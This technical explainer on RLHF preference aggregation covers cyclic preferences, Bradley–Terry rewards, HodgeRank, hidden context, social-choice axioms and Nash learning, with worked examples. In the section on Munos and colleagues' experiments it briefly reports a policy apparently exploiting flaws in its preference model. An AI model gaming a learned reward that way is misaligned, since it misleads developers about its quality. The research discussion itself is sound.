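### How sampling can decide the ranking

When people compare some pairs more often than others, the first-order condition still holds, but rewards may not follow average win rates. In a symmetric cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of comparisons. If each pair is compared equally often, every response wins half its comparisons and all three rewards are equal, so training doesn't change the policy.

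Now suppose people compare A with B ten times as often as they compare either with C. The preferences are the same, but the fit has to get A's many wins over B nearly right. C won half its comparisons, so its reward must lie midway between the other two. The condition for A then becomes

10 · σ(d) + σ(d/2) = 10 · 0.7 + 0.3 = 7.3,

where d is A's lead over B. The solution is d ≈ 0.71, which gives rewards of 0 for A, −0.36 for C and −0.71 for B. The order A, C, B gets two of the three majorities backwards. With β at 0.1 and equal starting shares, the policy now gives A 97% of the time. If people had compared B with C ten times as often instead, B would have come first, and with C and A it would have been C.

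Such a schedule can arise unintentionally in RLHF. The pairs usually come from the model itself, so people see a pair often if the model often produces both responses. A model that gives A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time will produce the pair A and B 4.5 times as often as either of the other pairs. When preferences form a cycle, the starting model's response frequencies can therefore determine which response gets the highest reward. If preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model instead, uneven sampling would make some estimates less precise but would not change the values that the fitted rewards approach as data accumulate.

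### Measuring what a score leaves out

HodgeRank, a method that Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim, Yuan Yao and Yinyu Ye introduced in 2011, measures how much of a set of comparisons a score cannot express. It uses a Hodge decomposition to split the comparisons into a part that comes from differences in score and a cyclic part.

One version starts from the log-odds of each pair, log(p/(1 − p)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so the log-odds must sum to zero around any loop. In the three-response example, the log-odds are 2.20 for A over B, 0.41 for B over C and 0.85 for C over A, which sum to 3.45. Dividing this sum equally among the three pairs gives each a cyclic part of 1.15. Subtracting it from each pair's log-odds leaves values that sum to zero, so a set of scores can match them exactly.

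| Comparison | Log-odds | Part a score can express | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |
| C over A | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |
| Sum of squares | 5.71 | 1.74 | 3.97 |

The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole, so we can express the cyclic part as a share, which here is 3.97 out of 5.71, or 69%. The share is 100% for the symmetric 70% cycle and zero for data that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

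With more responses, the method chooses scores s to minimise

sum over pairs of n(i, j) · [log-odds of i over j − (s(i) − s(j))]²,

and whatever remains is circular. If people have compared every pair, all of the remainder can be traced to loops of three responses. If they haven't, some of it may belong only to longer loops. For example, people might compare A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, but never A with C or B with D. These data contain no triangle to check, and any inconsistency shows up only around the full loop of four.

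The resulting scores differ from the Bradley–Terry rewards. In the example, the scores are 0 for A, −0.30 for C and −1.05 for B, which is the same order as the Bradley–Terry rewards but with larger gaps. The two methods can also rank responses differently, because raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% changes the log-odds a lot but the Borda score very little.

The cyclic part can be large even when the majorities do not form a cycle. If A won 70% of its comparisons with C instead of losing 70%, the majorities would give the consistent order A, B, C, but the log-odds around the loop would still sum to 1.76, and the cyclic share would be 18%. HodgeRank on log-odds therefore measures departures from the Bradley–Terry model, and finding a Condorcet cycle requires checking which way each majority goes. The method also needs several judgments of each pair, because a single judgment gives a win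 rate of 0 or 100%, which makes the log-odds infinite.

### When some score matches every majority

A developer might want only a score that is higher for whichever response most people prefer, even if it doesn't give the correct percentages. Liu, Long and colleagues prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*) that, assuming no pair is exactly tied, such a score exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Without ties or cycles, the majority preference is complete and transitive, so a score exists for the same reason it does for a single person.

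They also show that looking for cycles of three responses is enough. Suppose the majority prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If it also prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it prefers A to C instead, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

In this theorem, a score represents the preferences if it gets the direction of each majority right, regardless of the majority's size. A score with A above B above C therefore represents the consistent percentages in the previous section, even though no Bradley–Terry model fits them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a score when one exists. Liu and colleagues give an example with five raters and three responses, X, Y and Z. Two raters rank them X, Y, Z and three rank them Z, X, Y. Three of the five prefer Z to each of the others, so Z is the Condorcet winner,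 and the order Z, X, Y matches every majority. But X has a higher Borda score than Z, 70% to 60%, because all five raters prefer X to Y. The Bradley–Terry fit gives X a reward of 0, Z about −0.31 and Y about −1.55. A policy that starts with equal probabilities for the three responses and trains with β at 0.1 will give X about 95% of the time.

The more striking theorem in the paper concerns how often cycles arise. For three responses, a simulation found that about 6% of all possible mixtures of the six rankings produce a cycle. For n responses and at least three raters, each of whom independently draws a ranking at random, the probability of a cycle somewhere is at least

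1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂ · n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It approaches one exponentially fast as responses multiply.

If three raters each rank three responses at random, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible outcomes, and the majority preference is cyclic in 12 of them, or 5.6%. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, and the rankings within one triple are independent of those within another. The probability that none of the ten is cyclic is (17/18)^10, about 56%, so a cycle appears at least 43% of the time. With 300 responses, a cycle appears more than 99% of the time. These estimates are low because they ignore cycles in overlapping triples.

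Liu and colleagues acknowledge that completely random rankings are unrealistic, so they extend the result to a model in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight λ. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all weights lie between two fixed positive limits, the probability of a cycle still approaches one, though the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

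This extension is weaker evidence against reward models than it seems. In the model, a rater prefers i to j with probability λ(i)/(λ(i) + λ(j)), which is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards log λ. If very many such raters judged a fixed set of responses whose weights all differed, the majority would prefer the higher-weight response in every pair, so there would be no cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel's rankings are partly random. These cycles are real if the panel is the whole population that matters, but if it is a sample from a larger population of the same kind, a single reward describes that population perfectly.

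Real rankings are also unlikely to be independent in the way the theorem requires, because people judge responses by shared criteria. Suppose some responses differ only in length, and each rater has an ideal length and prefers the closer of any two responses on the same side of it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and no individual ties, such preferences never produce a majority cycle, however many options there are. Black's condition will often fail too, since responses differ in more ways than length. But the example shows that having many responses is not enough to create cycles. The theorem assumes a particular pattern of disagreement, and how common cycles are in practice depends on how people actually disagree.

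A cycle may also be harmless if another response beats every response in it. Liu and colleagues describe four responses, three of which form a cycle while the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes. No score can match every majority, but one that ranks the fourth response first gets the most important thing right. In their model, however, the probability that some response beats all the others goes to zero as the number of responses, n, grows. With three raters, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The probability still goes to zero if some raters, always fewer than half, have arbitrary rankings, as long as the remaining raters draw theirs independently.

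### Hidden context

Cycles and other choices that a single reward can't fit often arise because the choices depend on something missing from the reward model's input, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. It may be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received, the day of the week, or a passing lapse of attention. For example, if the model's input included the room Jim's advisor had just left, it could rank the three meeting places correctly every time. But no fact about the occasion would make the Christmas ornament buyer's preferences transitive.

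Formally, if a person in context z gets utility u(x, z) from response x, and there are no ties, the reward model sees only the average

p(x, y) = probability, over contexts z, that u(x, z) > u(y, z).

The Borda result shows how the model combines contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a response's Borda score equals its average percentile across contexts, where its percentile in each context is the share of responses it outranks. Percentiles depend on which responses are better but not on how much better they are, so strong preferences count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

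Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to the other 80%. Its average value is 0.2 · 10 − 0.8 · 1 = 1.2 points, but responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so a chatbot trained with the reward model learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that no fitting method can always identify the response with the higher average utility, even from unlimited comparisons. Giving strong preferences less weight is sometimes an advantage, though, because it limits the influence of a small group with extreme views. And if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response,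 the Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility.

Raters can also exploit the Borda rule by misreporting their preferences. In the five-rater example, three raters rank the responses Z, X, Y, but X gets the highest reward. If two of these three claim to prefer Y to X, the Borda score of X falls from 70% to 50% while Z stays at 60%, so Z gets the highest reward instead.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in real training data. Anthropic had released comparisons in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The researchers fitted reward models to each half of the data and to the whole. They then tested the models on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

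| Training data | Harmful response gets the higher reward | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model gives the harmful response a higher reward in a quarter of cases because it is fitted to both kinds of judgment without information about which instruction each rater was following. Any method that averages the two kinds of judgment would probably give an intermediate result, so this finding illustrates hidden context more than the Borda rule in particular.

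The study's remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of one number. A wide range suggests hidden context. The visible text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. When the researchers judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range, one version of the method ranked the harmful response higher in 13.4% of cases, down from 32.1%, and was no less accurate on helpfulness.

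A range of utilities for each response can represent some cycles, just as three dice can be numbered so that the first usually beats the second, the second usually beats the third, and the third usually beats the first. It can't represent the three-response example, because each draw of three utilities puts the responses in a consistent order, and no mixture of consistent orders produces those percentages.

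### Failures without cycles

The five raters with no cycle and the wrong winner raise a broader question about what we should expect from a method that merges many people's preferences. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, approaches it through axioms, minimum standards that a voting rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

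- *Pareto optimality:* if everyone prefers x to y, x must rank above y.
- *Pairwise majority consistency:* if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce it, the reward model must produce it.

In the five-rater example, the Bradley–Terry fit violates majority consistency by ranking X above Z. But it respects unanimous preferences if it can assign any reward to each response and each rater ranks the responses consistently. If every rater prefers x to y, each also prefers x to everything they rank below y, so x has the higher Borda score.

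Ge and colleagues show that even this guarantee fails for linear reward models, which score each response by a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, with adjustable weights. Their proof uses six responses, each described by two features. In the version below, which adds specific numbers, 60% of raters give the features weights of 1 and 4, and the other 40% give them weights of −1 and 0.

| Response | Features | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% |
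|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 |
| a′ | 1.99, 1 | 5.99 | −1.99 |
| b | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 |
| b′ | 0.99, 1 | 4.99 | −0.99 |
| c′ | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every rater prefers c′ to c, but the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks c′ below c. Its weights are about 0.27 and 0.01, which give c′ a reward of about −0.003 and c a reward of 0. The pair has almost no influence on the weights, because c′ and c are nearly identical and get nearly the same reward under any moderate weights. The larger differences between the other responses determine the fit. The result also violates majority consistency, since 60% of raters share one ranking and the model doesn't reproduce it.

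The theorem covers a broad family of convex losses, so replacing the logistic curve with another common choice doesn't help. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since reached the same conclusion about linear rewards. Ge and colleagues propose a more complicated rule that meets both axioms. It builds on the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in majority votes. The new rule starts with the responses that some set of weights could rank first and gives first place to the one with the most wins. It fills each later place the same way and never reverses a unanimous preference.

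How far the result applies to language models depends on its assumption that the features are fixed. Ge and colleagues note that a neural reward model is linear in the features its final layer receives. But training normally changes those features, and a network that learned to distinguish c′ from c could score them correctly. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't claim that their rule outperforms ordinary RLHF in practice.

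### A defence of RLHF, and its conditions

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, by the same five researchers who proved the theorem about Condorcet cycles, tries to explain why RLHF works well even though it violates most of these standards. Its explanation is that developers usually collect only one judgment per pair. If exactly one rater judges each pair of responses to a prompt, every observed win rate is 0 or 100%. A response's Borda score then depends only on how many others it beat, so the Borda and Copeland rules give the same ranking. If one response beat all the others, it has the most wins and gets the highest reward. If the judgments contain no cycle, the rewards rank the responses in the same order as the judgments.

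Consistent judgments of this kind have no best-fitting rewards, because the loss keeps falling as the gaps between rewards widen without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues include a small penalty on large rewards in their version of the loss. The penalty keeps the rewards finite and preserves their order.

A more serious problem is that the "majority" in this result is a single rater. Suppose each pair of X, Y and Z is judged by one of the five raters, drawn at random separately for each pair. X always beats Y, and Z beats each of the others 60% of the time. Z therefore wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time. X wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the judgments form a cycle and all three rewards are equal. The reward model fits the judgments it received, but it ranks X first more often than Z, the response most raters prefer. If the model treats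 many similar prompts alike, it effectively pools their judgments, so the win rates return to 100%, 60% and 60% and X comes first again.

The assumption also requires a judgment of every pair. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 work on training models to follow instructions as evidence that developers collect such data. Each rater in that work received four to nine responses to rank. A ranking covers every pair but can't contain a cycle, so this data would hide any cyclic preferences the rater had. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement between RLHF and majorities "largely incidental", a result of the cost of collecting more judgments.

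They suggest that developers who do collect several judgments per pair take a majority vote on each pair, then fit the reward model to the winners. The resulting rewards follow the Copeland rule. If every rater gives a complete ranking, the rewards also satisfy both axioms and always put a Condorcet winner first. With the five raters, Z beats both other responses and so gets the highest reward. Ge and colleagues had already studied the same loss for linear reward models, where it ensures majority consistency but can still reverse a unanimous preference.

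In the three-response example, each response has one win and one loss under majority vote, so all three get the same reward and the policy keeps choosing each a third of the time. This discards the fact that A beat B far more decisively than B beat C, but it also makes the policy harder for a rival to beat. The best single response against the equal mixture is A, which people would prefer in 57% of comparisons, whereas they would prefer C in 66% of comparisons against the policy trained on the ordinary rewards.

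## Can a model be trained on cyclic preferences without a single reward?

Developers can train a model without a single reward by modelling how often people prefer one response to another, then training a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In theory, this works for any cycle. There is little evidence that people prefer the results, because researchers have mostly tested these methods on cycles they constructed or on benchmarks that don't measure cycles.

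### Training as a game

At Google DeepMind, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the reward model with a preference model. It reads a prompt and two responses and returns P(x over y), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers x to y. Developers fit it to the usual comparisons by minimising

Loss(P) = − average of log P(chosen over rejected).

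The preference model's estimate for one pair doesn't constrain its estimates for the others, so it can learn all three percentages in the three-response example. With unlimited data, its estimates also don't depend on how often people compared each pair, whereas fitted rewards do when preferences form a cycle.

The next step extends preferences from responses to policies. P(π over π′) is the average of P(y over y′) when y comes from policy π and y′ from policy π′. Training then looks for the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent:

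choose π to maximise the minimum, over all π′, of P(π over π′).

This is a two-player game in which each player picks a policy and one player's win is the other's loss. No policy can win more than half the time against every opponent, because one possible opponent is an exact copy of itself. But John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

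As in RLHF, there is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, and both players pay it:

P_β(π over π′) = P(π over π′) − β · KL(π, π₀) + β · KL(π′, π₀).

Munos and colleagues include the penalty because the preference model is more accurate on responses like those it was trained on, and because developers may want to stay near a policy they know to be safe. The penalty also ensures a unique equilibrium. Since the penalty is zero for π₀, the equilibrium policy π must beat π₀ with probability at least 1/2 + β · KL(π, π₀).

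### The equilibrium of the three-response example

Without the penalty, the example has an exact solution. Suppose the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. An opponent who always answers A does 40 points better than even against B and 20 points worse than even against C. The advantages of the three simplest opponents, in percentage points, are:

- always A: 40b − 20c
- always B: 10c − 40a
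- always C: 20a − 10b

The policy is safe if none of these is positive. That requires b to be at most half of c, c at most four times a, and a at most half of b. All three conditions can hold only if a, b and c are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so the equilibrium gives A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7.

A has the highest fitted reward but gets the least weight here, because a response's weight depends on how much of it is needed to counter an opponent. An opponent who answers A wins 90% of the time against B, and only C beats A, so the policy must give C a lot of weight. An opponent who answers B does only 10 points better than even against C, and a little A is enough to offset that. If A beat B in 99% of comparisons instead of 90%, A's share would fall from 14% to 13%, while C's would rise to 62%.

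With the penalty, the result also depends on π₀. The table shows the equilibrium when π₀ gives each response a third of the time.

| Penalty β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 20% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| None | 14% | 29% | 57% |

A strong penalty keeps both players close to π₀, which favours A because it does best against an average opponent. As the penalty weakens, the opponent can favour particular responses, and C becomes more valuable as a defence against A.

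Without the penalty, every response, and therefore every policy, scores exactly 50% against the equilibrium. People would be evenly split between the equilibrium and the starting policy, and between the equilibrium and the policy that ordinary RLHF produces, even though they would prefer the RLHF policy to the starting policy. The equilibrium's advantage is that no policy beats it, whereas a model that always answers C beats the RLHF policy.

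### Lotteries in voting theory

Germain Kreweras proposed this solution in voting theory in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984. They considered elections in which the winner is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the votes. The solution, called a maximal lottery, is a set of probabilities that no other set beats in the expected margin of votes. If we replace candidates with responses, this is the equilibrium of the game without the penalty. Liu and colleagues cite work from 2025 by Maura-Rivero and others that connects voting theory and language models.

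Duplicating a response does not change the weights of the other responses in a maximal lottery. If the three-response example gains an exact copy of C, the two copies share C's weight of 4/7, and A and B keep theirs. The copy does change the Bradley–Terry ranking. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, A's average win rate falls from 60% to 50%, because A is now compared with two copies of C, and C's becomes 53%. C then gets a higher reward than A, although nobody's preferences have changed.

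Liu and colleagues also prove that, with no exact ties and a penalty close to zero, the equilibrium is a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it mixes responses. If no opponent beats a policy that always gives response y, then no response beats y, so without ties y beats all the others and is the Condorcet winner. Conversely, a Condorcet winner beats any policy that sometimes gives something else, so the only policy that no opponent beats is the one that always gives the winner.

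If there is no Condorcet winner, the policy must mix at least three responses. If it mixed only two, an opponent who always gave the better one would win more than half the time. Liu and colleagues also show that the equilibrium uses only responses from the top group, the smallest set whose members each beat everything outside it, but may leave some of them out. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, but the equilibrium chooses equally among only three. The fourth beats one of those three but wins only 44% of the time against the mixture.

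This theorem means that Nash learning can help even when preferences contain no cycle. With the five raters, it would choose the Condorcet winner, Z, rather than X, which gets the highest Bradley–Terry reward.

If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, that response is a Condorcet winner. The Nash equilibrium without a penalty then gives it every time, and the output doesn't reflect what the other 49% prefer. Liu and colleagues claim that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences, but they acknowledge that both it and reward-based learning collapse to a single response in such cases. Their argument for diversity relies on Condorcet winners being rare, as they are in their model of partly random rankings.

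### Reaching the equilibrium

If preferences are cyclic, repeatedly training the policy to beat its latest version can go on forever without reaching the equilibrium. The best reply to always answering A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. Averaging all the past policies fixes this in theory, but for language models it would require storing many large models and sampling from each.

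Munos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Nash-MD, in which the policy competes against a blend of itself and the starting policy. At each step, with a step size η, the blend is

blend(y) = π(y)^(1 − ηβ) · π₀(y)^(ηβ) / Z,

and the next policy is

new π(y) = blend(y) · e^(η · P(y over blend)) / Z′,

where Z and Z′ make the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example, with η = 1 and equal starting shares, the first step raises A to 35.5% and C to 34.4% and lowers B to 30.1%. As A becomes more common, C wins more often and starts to gain on it.

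They prove that the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, with

KL(equilibrium, π after T steps) ≤ 8 / (β² · (T + 1)).

The proof covers policies that can give each response any probability and estimate win rates exactly. For language models they use an approximation. The current policy writes one response y, the blend writes another, y′, and the policy becomes more or less likely to produce y according to the sign and size of

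P(y over y′) − 1/2 − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

This serves as the reward, but it changes with the opponent's response. In the experiments, β was 0.008 and training lasted 10,000 steps. Even if the theorem applied directly, its upper bound on the KL divergence would be about 12.5, which is far too loose to show that the policy had reached the equilibrium.

The experiments, now mainly of historical interest, involved summarising Reddit posts. The researchers fitted a preference model and a reward model to 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. On held-out pairs, the preference model agreed with people about 78% of the time and the reward model about 76%. The researchers then trained several policies and had Google's PaLM 2 Large, rather than people, choose between their summaries. The table gives some of the win rates, with margins of error of at most 2.3 points.

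| Policy | Against the starting policy | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – |
| Trained against itself | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, blend with 12.5% weight on the starting policy | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Trained only against the starting policy | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The last row illustrates the danger of training against a fixed opponent. That policy was trained only to beat the starting policy, but it did so less often than the others and lost to RLHF 85% of the time. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited flaws in the preference model.

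The researchers don't claim that Nash-MD's 59.8% shows it to be better than RLHF. The two methods used different learned models, and they say a fair comparison would have to account for the quality of those models. The result also provides little evidence about cycles, because Nash-MD with the 12.5% blend beat all 13 other policies, making it a Condorcet winner among them. The full table of win rates does contain a cycle, in which RLHF beats the self-trained policy (51.1%), which beats a Nash-MD policy with an equal blend (50.1%), which beats RLHF (50.1%). But none of these win rates differs from 50% by more than the margin of error.

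### Giving each response a vector

A preference model that reads two responses together becomes expensive when there are many to compare. Ranking ten responses takes 45 readings and ranking 100 takes 4,950, while a reward model needs 10 and 100. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, add that the answer can depend on which response comes first in the input. Their General Preference Model, released in 2024, reads each response once and turns it into a vector, a short list of numbers. A formula then compares any two vectors x and y. With two numbers per vector, it is

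s(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁, and P(x over y) = σ(s(x, y)).

For longer vectors, s is the sum of this calculation over each pair of numbers. Swapping x and y reverses the sign of s, so the order of the responses can't affect the prediction. If the second number is 1 for every response, s is the difference between the first numbers, which gives the Bradley–Terry model again.

The formula can represent cycles because it depends on the direction of the vectors. One vector, x, beats another, y, when y points less than half a turn anticlockwise from x, so three vectors evenly spaced around a circle each beat the next. The vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 2.20) and C = (−0.185, −0.85) reproduce all three percentages in the three-response example. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough vectors can match any set of win rates strictly between 0 and 100%. In practice, they fix the length of every vector at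 one and multiply each pair of numbers by a weight that depends on the prompt. The example then needs four numbers per response instead of two, because the log-odds of A over B exceed the other two log-odds combined.

To test the model on cycles, the experimenters built four data sets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that GPT-4 had rated separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each data set cycles through three of these criteria, such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The experimenters constructed these cycles from an AI's ratings rather than finding them in human choices.

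| Data set | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle 1 | 62.4% | 100% |
| Cycle 2 | 61.6% | 100% |
| Cycle 3 | 50.0% | 100% |
| Cycle 4 | 62.9% | 100% |

In a cycle of three, a score can get at most two pairs right, so if each cycle contributes all its pairs, the highest possible accuracy is 67%. Three of the four Bradley–Terry results are close to that limit, although Zhang and colleagues describe the results as similar to random guessing. The experiment confirms that vectors, unlike scores, can represent a cycle, which was already clear from the mathematics.

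On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the General Preference Model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model, Gemma-2B, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with the larger Llama 3.1 8B. These are the best results from four vector lengths. RewardBench tests models on separate pairs of responses, which can't reveal a cycle, so the gains may come from the vectors' added flexibility rather than from representing cyclic preferences. Bakshi and colleagues let scores for Chatbot Arena's models contain cycles, but this hardly improved predictions of held-out human votes.

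### Self-play with preference scores

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with their model, using two versions of self-play. In self-play preference optimisation, which Wu and others introduced in 2024, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt and the preference model estimates how often each would beat the rest. Training then aims for

new π(y) = current π(y) · e^(η · win rate of y) / Z.

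The policy therefore competes with itself, without the blend that Nash-MD uses. The version by Zhang and colleagues, General Preference Optimization, replaces the win rate with the average score s. They prove that the average of the policies over many rounds approaches an equilibrium, though developers normally keep only the last policy.

Using s changes the game because s measures log-odds, which give extra weight to lopsided preferences. In the three-response example, C's share in the equilibrium rises from 57% to 64% and A's falls from 14% to 12%. Always answering B would beat this policy in about 52% of comparisons, so the policy no longer has the guarantee that makes Nash learning attractive.

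The researchers tested the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. In all 12 settings, policies trained with the General Preference Model won more often than those trained with a Bradley–Terry reward. They also wrote longer responses, which AI judges tend to favour. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects for this, and it was lower with the General Preference Model in 10 of the 12 settings. In one setting, the average response grew from 1,969 to 3,249 tokens (word fragments), and the raw win rate rose from 38.6% to 41.5%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 40.4% to 39.0%. These results are weak evidence that the General Preference Model improved the responses.

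### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Cycles often occur among responses that also differ in overall quality. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the General Preference Model may have trouble representing a response that beats every member of a cycle. With two numbers per vector, the model can't do this. The vectors for the cycle's members would all have to lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from the winner's vector, but vectors within the same half turn have a consistent order, so they can't form a cycle. Using more numbers per vector makes it possible, but for any fixed number there is some cycle for which the model fails. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, who let the number of entries in each vector grow with the number of responses.

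The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model of Huang and colleagues therefore gives each response both a reward and a vector:

s(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + v(x)ᵀ W v(y).

The first part is the Bradley–Terry model. The second is the General Preference Model, whose matrix W makes the term change sign when x and y are swapped. The combined model can represent a response that beats every response in a cycle by giving it a high reward. The split resembles HodgeRank's, but the model learns it from text and can apply it to new responses. In the three-response example, the model could use HodgeRank's scores as rewards and represent the cyclic part by spacing the three responses' vectors evenly around a circle.

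The two parts are separate only if the vectors average to zero, because otherwise the second part can also contain a ranking. Huang and colleagues assume that the vectors spread evenly in all directions, but fixing each vector's length at one, as they do, doesn't guarantee an even spread.

Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization first trains the policy mainly on the ranking part of the game, then brings in the cyclic part later. The aim is to establish general quality before the policy has to deal with cycles.

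They too built their cycles from UltraFeedback's separate ratings, but mixed them with consistent rankings. On these data, their model learned faster than the General Preference Model and was more accurate. It also scored higher than both earlier models on RewardBench 2, for example by 1.23% with Gemma-2B. They emphasise its results on questions with several equally good answers, but these are ties rather than cycles, and a single reward can represent ties. The best policy trained with their method reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 46.8% on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge. It did better than policies trained by ordinary self-play with either earlier model. But this comparison changes both the preference model and the training method, and neither benchmark shows whether the improvement is related to cycles in human preferences.

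### A chain of replacements

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning is too pessimistic, since it prepares the policy for the worst possible opponent. They propose that a model improve its output by repeatedly replacing one response with another that people are likely to prefer. If U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x, the probability of replacing x with y is

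P(x → y) = π₀(y) · e^(U(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The process starts from π₀ and settles into stable proportions, which become the trained policy.

In the three-response example, let U be the log-odds of y over x and let π₀ give each response a third of the time.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After one step | 43% | 21% | 36% |
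| After two steps | 36% | 22% | 43% |
| Final proportions | 36% | 24% | 40% |

The first step almost reproduces the 42%, 21% and 37% that ordinary RLHF gives with β at 1. The second step accounts for the cycle and moves C ahead of A. Koriyama and Liang prove more generally that, when preferences are nearly transitive, the first step matches RLHF with a reward equal to each response's average U against π₀, and the second already captures the main effect of whatever the reward leaves out. They suggest that developers may need only two rounds of training if each round is expensive. Nash learning behaves the same way when preferences are nearly transitive. Even in the example, where the cycle is strong, its equilibrium with the same U and an equal penalty is 37% for A, 19% for B and 44% for C, which is close to the chain's.

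The chain's speed depends on how far U is from a sum of one term for x and one for y. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, that distance is zero and the chain finishes in one step. In the example the distance is 1.15, the size of the cyclic part that HodgeRank finds in each pair. The theorem then guarantees that each step removes at least 10% of the remaining error, and in the table the error falls much faster than that.

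Koriyama and Liang list theorems about convergence and the relation between methods as their contributions. They don't list any gains on human comparisons, so we can't yet tell from their work whether people benefit from a policy that takes cycles into account.

### Noisy estimates

A Nash equilibrium without a penalty can change completely when an estimated win rate changes slightly. Suppose C beats A in only 51% of comparisons in the example, and the other win rates stay the same. The equilibrium then gives C 78% of the time, A 20% and B 2%. At 49%, A is a Condorcet winner and the equilibrium gives it every time. Telling 51% from an even split takes thousands of votes on one pair, and a preference model will often have no votes on the pair in question.

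However, such a jump lowers win rates only slightly. The policy computed from the estimates would win at least 50% against any opponent if the estimates were right, so it wins at least 48% if every estimated win rate is within two points of the truth. The penalty also smooths the change. With β at 0.1 and equal starting shares, A's share goes from 53% to 56% rather than from 20% to 100%.

Neither reply helps if the preference model is badly wrong about unusual responses, and training tends to push the policy toward responses where it is wrong. Reward models have the same weakness, but a preference model has more to get right because it estimates a win rate for each pair of responses rather than a score for each response.

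### Do users want a random choice?

Munos and colleagues consider a mixture of responses fairer to people with different preferences. In their example, three groups of roughly equal size compare three responses, D, E and F. The first group prefers E to D, the second prefers D to F, and the third prefers F to E. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, a policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives D, and if it is slightly larger, the policy always gives E. In both cases, the Nash equilibrium gives each response with a probability close to one third.

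The mixture is balanced in this example, but it doesn't give each group a share of what it wants. D's share equals the size of the third group, E's the size of the second, and F's the size of the first, even though no group has a preference between the option whose share matches its size and the other options. If the first group shrinks, the policy gives F less often, although nobody in that group cared about F.

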